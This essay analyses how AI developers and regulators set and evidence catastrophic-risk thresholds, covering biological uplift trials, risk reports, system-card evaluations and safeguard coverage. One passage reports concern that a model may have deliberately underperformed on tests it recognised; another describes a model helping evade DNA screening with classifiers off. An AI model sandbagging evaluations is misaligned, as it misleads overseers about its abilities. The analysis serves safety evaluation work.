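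The same trial result can lead to opposite decisions, depending on what a developer must show about a model. Suppose a framework sets its threshold at a fivefold uplift, and a trial finds a threefold uplift with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 6. Because the interval includes five, the trial doesn't establish whether the model is over or under the threshold. A developer that adds safeguards only after showing that the model is over the threshold would not add them, while one that adds safeguards unless it can show that the model is under the threshold would have to.

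Anthropic could take the precaution partly because it had prepared for it. It had judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 but began building the protections anyway, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The protections were also narrow. The new classifiers targeted long, end-to-end help with weapons and ignored single facts that anyone can look up. For security, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that stealing the model's very large weights would take long enough for someone to notice. It reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

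Anthropic also used the same evidence to rule out the need for protections stricter than ASL-3. It therefore considered its tests too weak to show that Opus 4 was below one threshold but strong enough to show that it was below the next.

OpenAI later reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use a computer. The company treated the model as having High capability in biology, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, but acknowledged having no "definitive evidence" of this.

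### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic now weighs its evidence in periodic risk reports. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, covers what the reports must contain, what the company may redact and how outsiders review them. The *Risk Report* (2026) published in August assesses the risks from misaligned models, automated AI research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rates all four as low.

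Two of these ratings had risen, both because something had gone wrong in practice rather than because of a new benchmark score. Anthropic moved misalignment up from "very low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for known weapons rose after Anthropic discovered that some of its filters had not been running.

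For automated AI research, both the threshold and the evidence changed. *Autonomy Threat Models*, which summarizes an earlier version of the policy, describes the concern as AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed review by a writer who follows AI closely, calls the new definition more specific and harder to parse, but acceptable.

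Anthropic's best tests of research tasks have saturated, so it relies more on evidence from its own work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic believes AI has made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It can count the code directly but has to estimate the speedup, because it can't observe how fast its research would have gone without AI.

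One remaining test measures how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. But Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of capability, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of ordinary progress. A framework that tracked only the general index could have missed a large gain in the ability that matters most for this risk. If it covered only publicly released models, it would also have missed Model 2.

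The evaluator METR had already criticised this kind of evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion about automated research but found the published evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, citing its own research on how badly people judge such matters. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could automate all of it. Estimating the speed of research, as Anthropic did in August, at least addresses that possibility.

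Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for novel weapons to whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. This gives evaluators a clearer question, because specialists can compare the model's advice with their own. Mowshowitz considers substituting for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other ways a model could help. The narrower threshold would not cover a model that made a new weapon easier to develop without giving the kind of advice a specialist would.

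The answer still depends on a few people. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic's judgement relied mostly on experts trying to get strategic advice and new ideas from the model. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If each of three experts independently had an even chance of noticing a dangerous ability, all three would miss it one time in eight. They would all miss it more often if they had similar training and tried similar things.

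### The biological tests of GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company separates biological tests for its High threshold from tests for its Critical threshold, and lists other assessments as informational. The results and their roles were:

| Evidence | What it measured | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
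| Tests for High | Scores fell slightly | Supported a rating that earlier models already had |
| Tests for Critical | Scores rose slightly overall | OpenAI kept the rating at High |
| Bio-Probe | Predictions about 21 unpublished experiments | Exploratory |
| EUREKA-Bench | Accuracy and novelty of new methods in computational biology | Exploratory |
| Simulated laboratory project | How much of several weeks' work the model could do alone | Exploratory, with no level of concern yet |
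| Questioning by two pandemic experts | Whether open-ended prompts produced new threats | Pilot |

The tests for High could hardly have changed the outcome, because OpenAI had already treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology. The safeguards were in place, and a slightly lower score was no reason to remove them. OpenAI still had to decide whether the new models had reached Critical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that they had but is not confident. He also worries that the models may have deliberately underperformed, since OpenAI found that Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

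The exploratory tests cover abilities that earlier benchmarks missed. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them. For Bio-Probe, seven academics supplied results they had not yet shared publicly. The model read about each experiment and a hypothesis, then estimated the probability that the experiment would support it. Using unshared results is a good way to prevent a model from relying on remembered answers, but 21 results are very few. If the experiments supported half of the hypotheses, a model would need to get at least 15 of the 21 right for its score to be significantly better than guessing at the usual 5% level.

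In Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory project, Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments and recover from mistakes without help. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know what result would be concerning. Evaluators can learn a lot from such a test, but it can't trigger a safeguard until someone decides which score should do so.

The two pandemic experts used a version of Astra without safeguards and kept their prompts simple, to imitate an attacker with no specialised knowledge. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. This is somewhat reassuring about novices looking for ideas, but much less so about specialists, who could ask better questions and build on a partial answer.

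Biological testing had its clearest effect on safeguards. SecureBio received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. With the separate biological classifiers turned off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade DNA order screening, whereas earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The full safeguards had blocked the requests throughout, so most users would never have encountered the weakness, but it would have mattered for anyone who bypassed the classifiers or had approval to work without them.

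### What governments ask for

California's SB 53 is much more specific about the harm than about the measurement. It defines catastrophic risk by the same limits as the Belfer Center's predictions: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers can choose the tests behind the thresholds they publish, so a company that relies on question sets and one that runs large human trials could both comply.

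Anthropic (2026) proposes legislation that defines covered developers in line with California's definition. It would apply to developers whose models require more than 10²⁵ training operations and who either have at least $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These figures determine which companies the law would cover and don't measure how dangerous their models are. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may need less computing in future, and that a threshold based on capability might then make sense.

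The federal government has gained early access to models without publishing a standard for judging them. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order said it imposed no licensing requirement. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell which results would worry officials.

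Even a voluntary arrangement can affect a release. After OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6, officials asked it to begin with a preview for a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI agreed. Without published criteria, another developer could not predict whether it would receive the same request.

### Competing proposals for what should count

Most frameworks already use capability ceilings as their thresholds. Evaluators can check a model against a ceiling before release without guessing how many people want to cause harm. An attacker can easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so capability may be the only thing its developer can usefully limit.

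Developers can also change the thresholds they set. Mowshowitz expects a leading company to change its threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects the company to act cautiously if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he is right, the rule constrains a company less than its own judgement does. He accepts that a rule nobody could ever relax would have to be weak, but he wants changes to be much harder to make while a release is pending. As another remedy, gentic.news proposes adding intermediate warning levels. Weak tests tend to produce the verdict "not crossed", and a warning level would let a developer respond before the evidence was complete.

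Berke, Haydon and colleagues (2026), in RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, apply the same if-then approach to AI tools built for the life sciences. They identify hazardous capabilities, set risk thresholds for them and match them to policy responses. Some responses are preparations that policymakers can make before a capability arrives, which the researchers argue is necessary because existing governance can't respond to new capabilities in near real time. A specialised tool should be easier to test than a general chatbot because it does fewer things. But a tool's ability is only the first stage of the chain, and a response based on it could restrict useful research even when the remaining stages are very hard.

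Human uplift is closer to the harm. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that it should become a core safety measure. They point out that testers who try to draw harmful answers out of a model usually stop once they succeed, without checking whether anyone could use the answers. They recommend testing people alone, the model alone and the two together. Comparing the combined results with those of people alone shows whether people benefit from the model. Comparing them with those of the model alone shows whether people add anything or merely pass on its answers.

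The usual objection to trials is that they are slow and must use safe substitutes for dangerous tasks. Small trials can also mislead. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the uplift ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that the model needs the closest scrutiny. But if 5% of people would succeed with or without the model, a trial with ten people in each group would still produce an infinite ratio about 24% of the time.

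Vaccaro and colleagues recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, which might be fivefold. Between trials, they would estimate new models' uplift from benchmark scores. They also suggest accepting a substitute task only if it predicts performance on similar tasks reasonably well, for example by explaining more than 25% of the variation. That is a low standard for a decision about weapons, because explaining 25% of the variation reduces the typical prediction error by only about 13%.

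Another approach ties each threshold to a particular kind of attacker. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of its policy. The threshold for novel weapons concerns well-resourced teams. This lets a developer match its safeguards to the people it is worried about. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the first threshold and responded with stronger classifiers, access controls and security.

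Real people may not fit the profiles. For example, the toxin researchers in Anthropic's September misuse cases were not the novices the company had designed its classifiers to stop. This is a good reason to add profiles rather than abandon them, because a framework that treated all users alike would have to block useful work by experts or allow dangerous help to novices. However, each new profile requires its own tests.

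Some developers would rather base the decision on tested safeguards, since a dangerous ability does little harm if users can't reach it. Testers can also find weaknesses for the developer to fix before release, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2. But these tests show only that a safeguard works when it is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, a gap that no jailbreak test on the public service would have found.

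If a classifier blocks 99% of hazardous requests but runs on only 90% of traffic, it blocks about 89% overall, and none from someone who finds the unprotected route. Anthropic's contractors are a much smaller group than the public and better known to the company, so the risk was probably limited. Supporters of tested safeguards can reply that developers can also measure coverage, for example by regularly sending harmless test requests through every route to the model and confirming that the classifier runs on them. Developers can also use several layers of safeguards, so that the model itself refuses when a classifier is missing.

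Finally, reported incidents involve real users and victims. Anthropic (2026) tries to estimate uplift from its misuse cases by asking how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an attacker's actions. Such cases could reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for. But a framework that waited for a catastrophic incident would respond too late, and reports are easy to misread. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes scientists using Claude to develop weapons, although Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm. Incidents are more useful as a reason to reopen an earlier decision, which is how Anthropic used them when it raised its misalignment rating.

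### The cost of being wrong

A developer can err by restricting a safe model or by releasing a dangerous one without enough protection. The first error denies people useful help. When Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. Anthropic says this allowed it to offer the model to people in other fields. Biologists lost useful help, but withholding the whole model would have denied its benefits to more people.

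The second error can be far more expensive, which is why a precaution may be worthwhile even if the model is probably safe. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the expected loss if it is, e the share of that loss that a safeguard would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguard. The safeguard is worth adopting on average if

p > C / (eL).

In a hypothetical case, a dangerous model would cause an expected loss of $10 billion, and a $50 million safeguard would prevent half of it. The safeguard is worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1%. A broader $500 million restriction that prevented the same loss would be worthwhile only above 10%. This is a strong argument for narrow protections like those on Opus 4, which can be justified on much weaker evidence than a block on a whole field of science.

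A test can be too weak to forecast harm and still change the decision. Suppose a developer puts the probability that its model is dangerous at 0.6%, and dangerous models fail a safety test three times as often as safe ones. If the model fails, the probability rises to about 1.8%. The model is still about 98% likely to be safe, but the $50 million safeguard is now worth its cost. A saturated test could not change the decision, because safe and dangerous models do equally well on it.

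Vaccaro and colleagues would not correct strictly for the number of statistical tests, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. But with 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a harmless model would have a 64% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. If each alarm led to a broad restriction, the restrictions could soon do more harm than good.

Because no test can prove that an ability is absent, a developer could also use "we can't rule it out" to justify almost any restriction, and a government could use it to block almost any release. To prevent this, a framework can state in advance what evidence would be enough to remove a precaution. Anthropic said publicly that it might lift the protections on Opus 4 if the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, but that phrase doesn't give outsiders a number to check.
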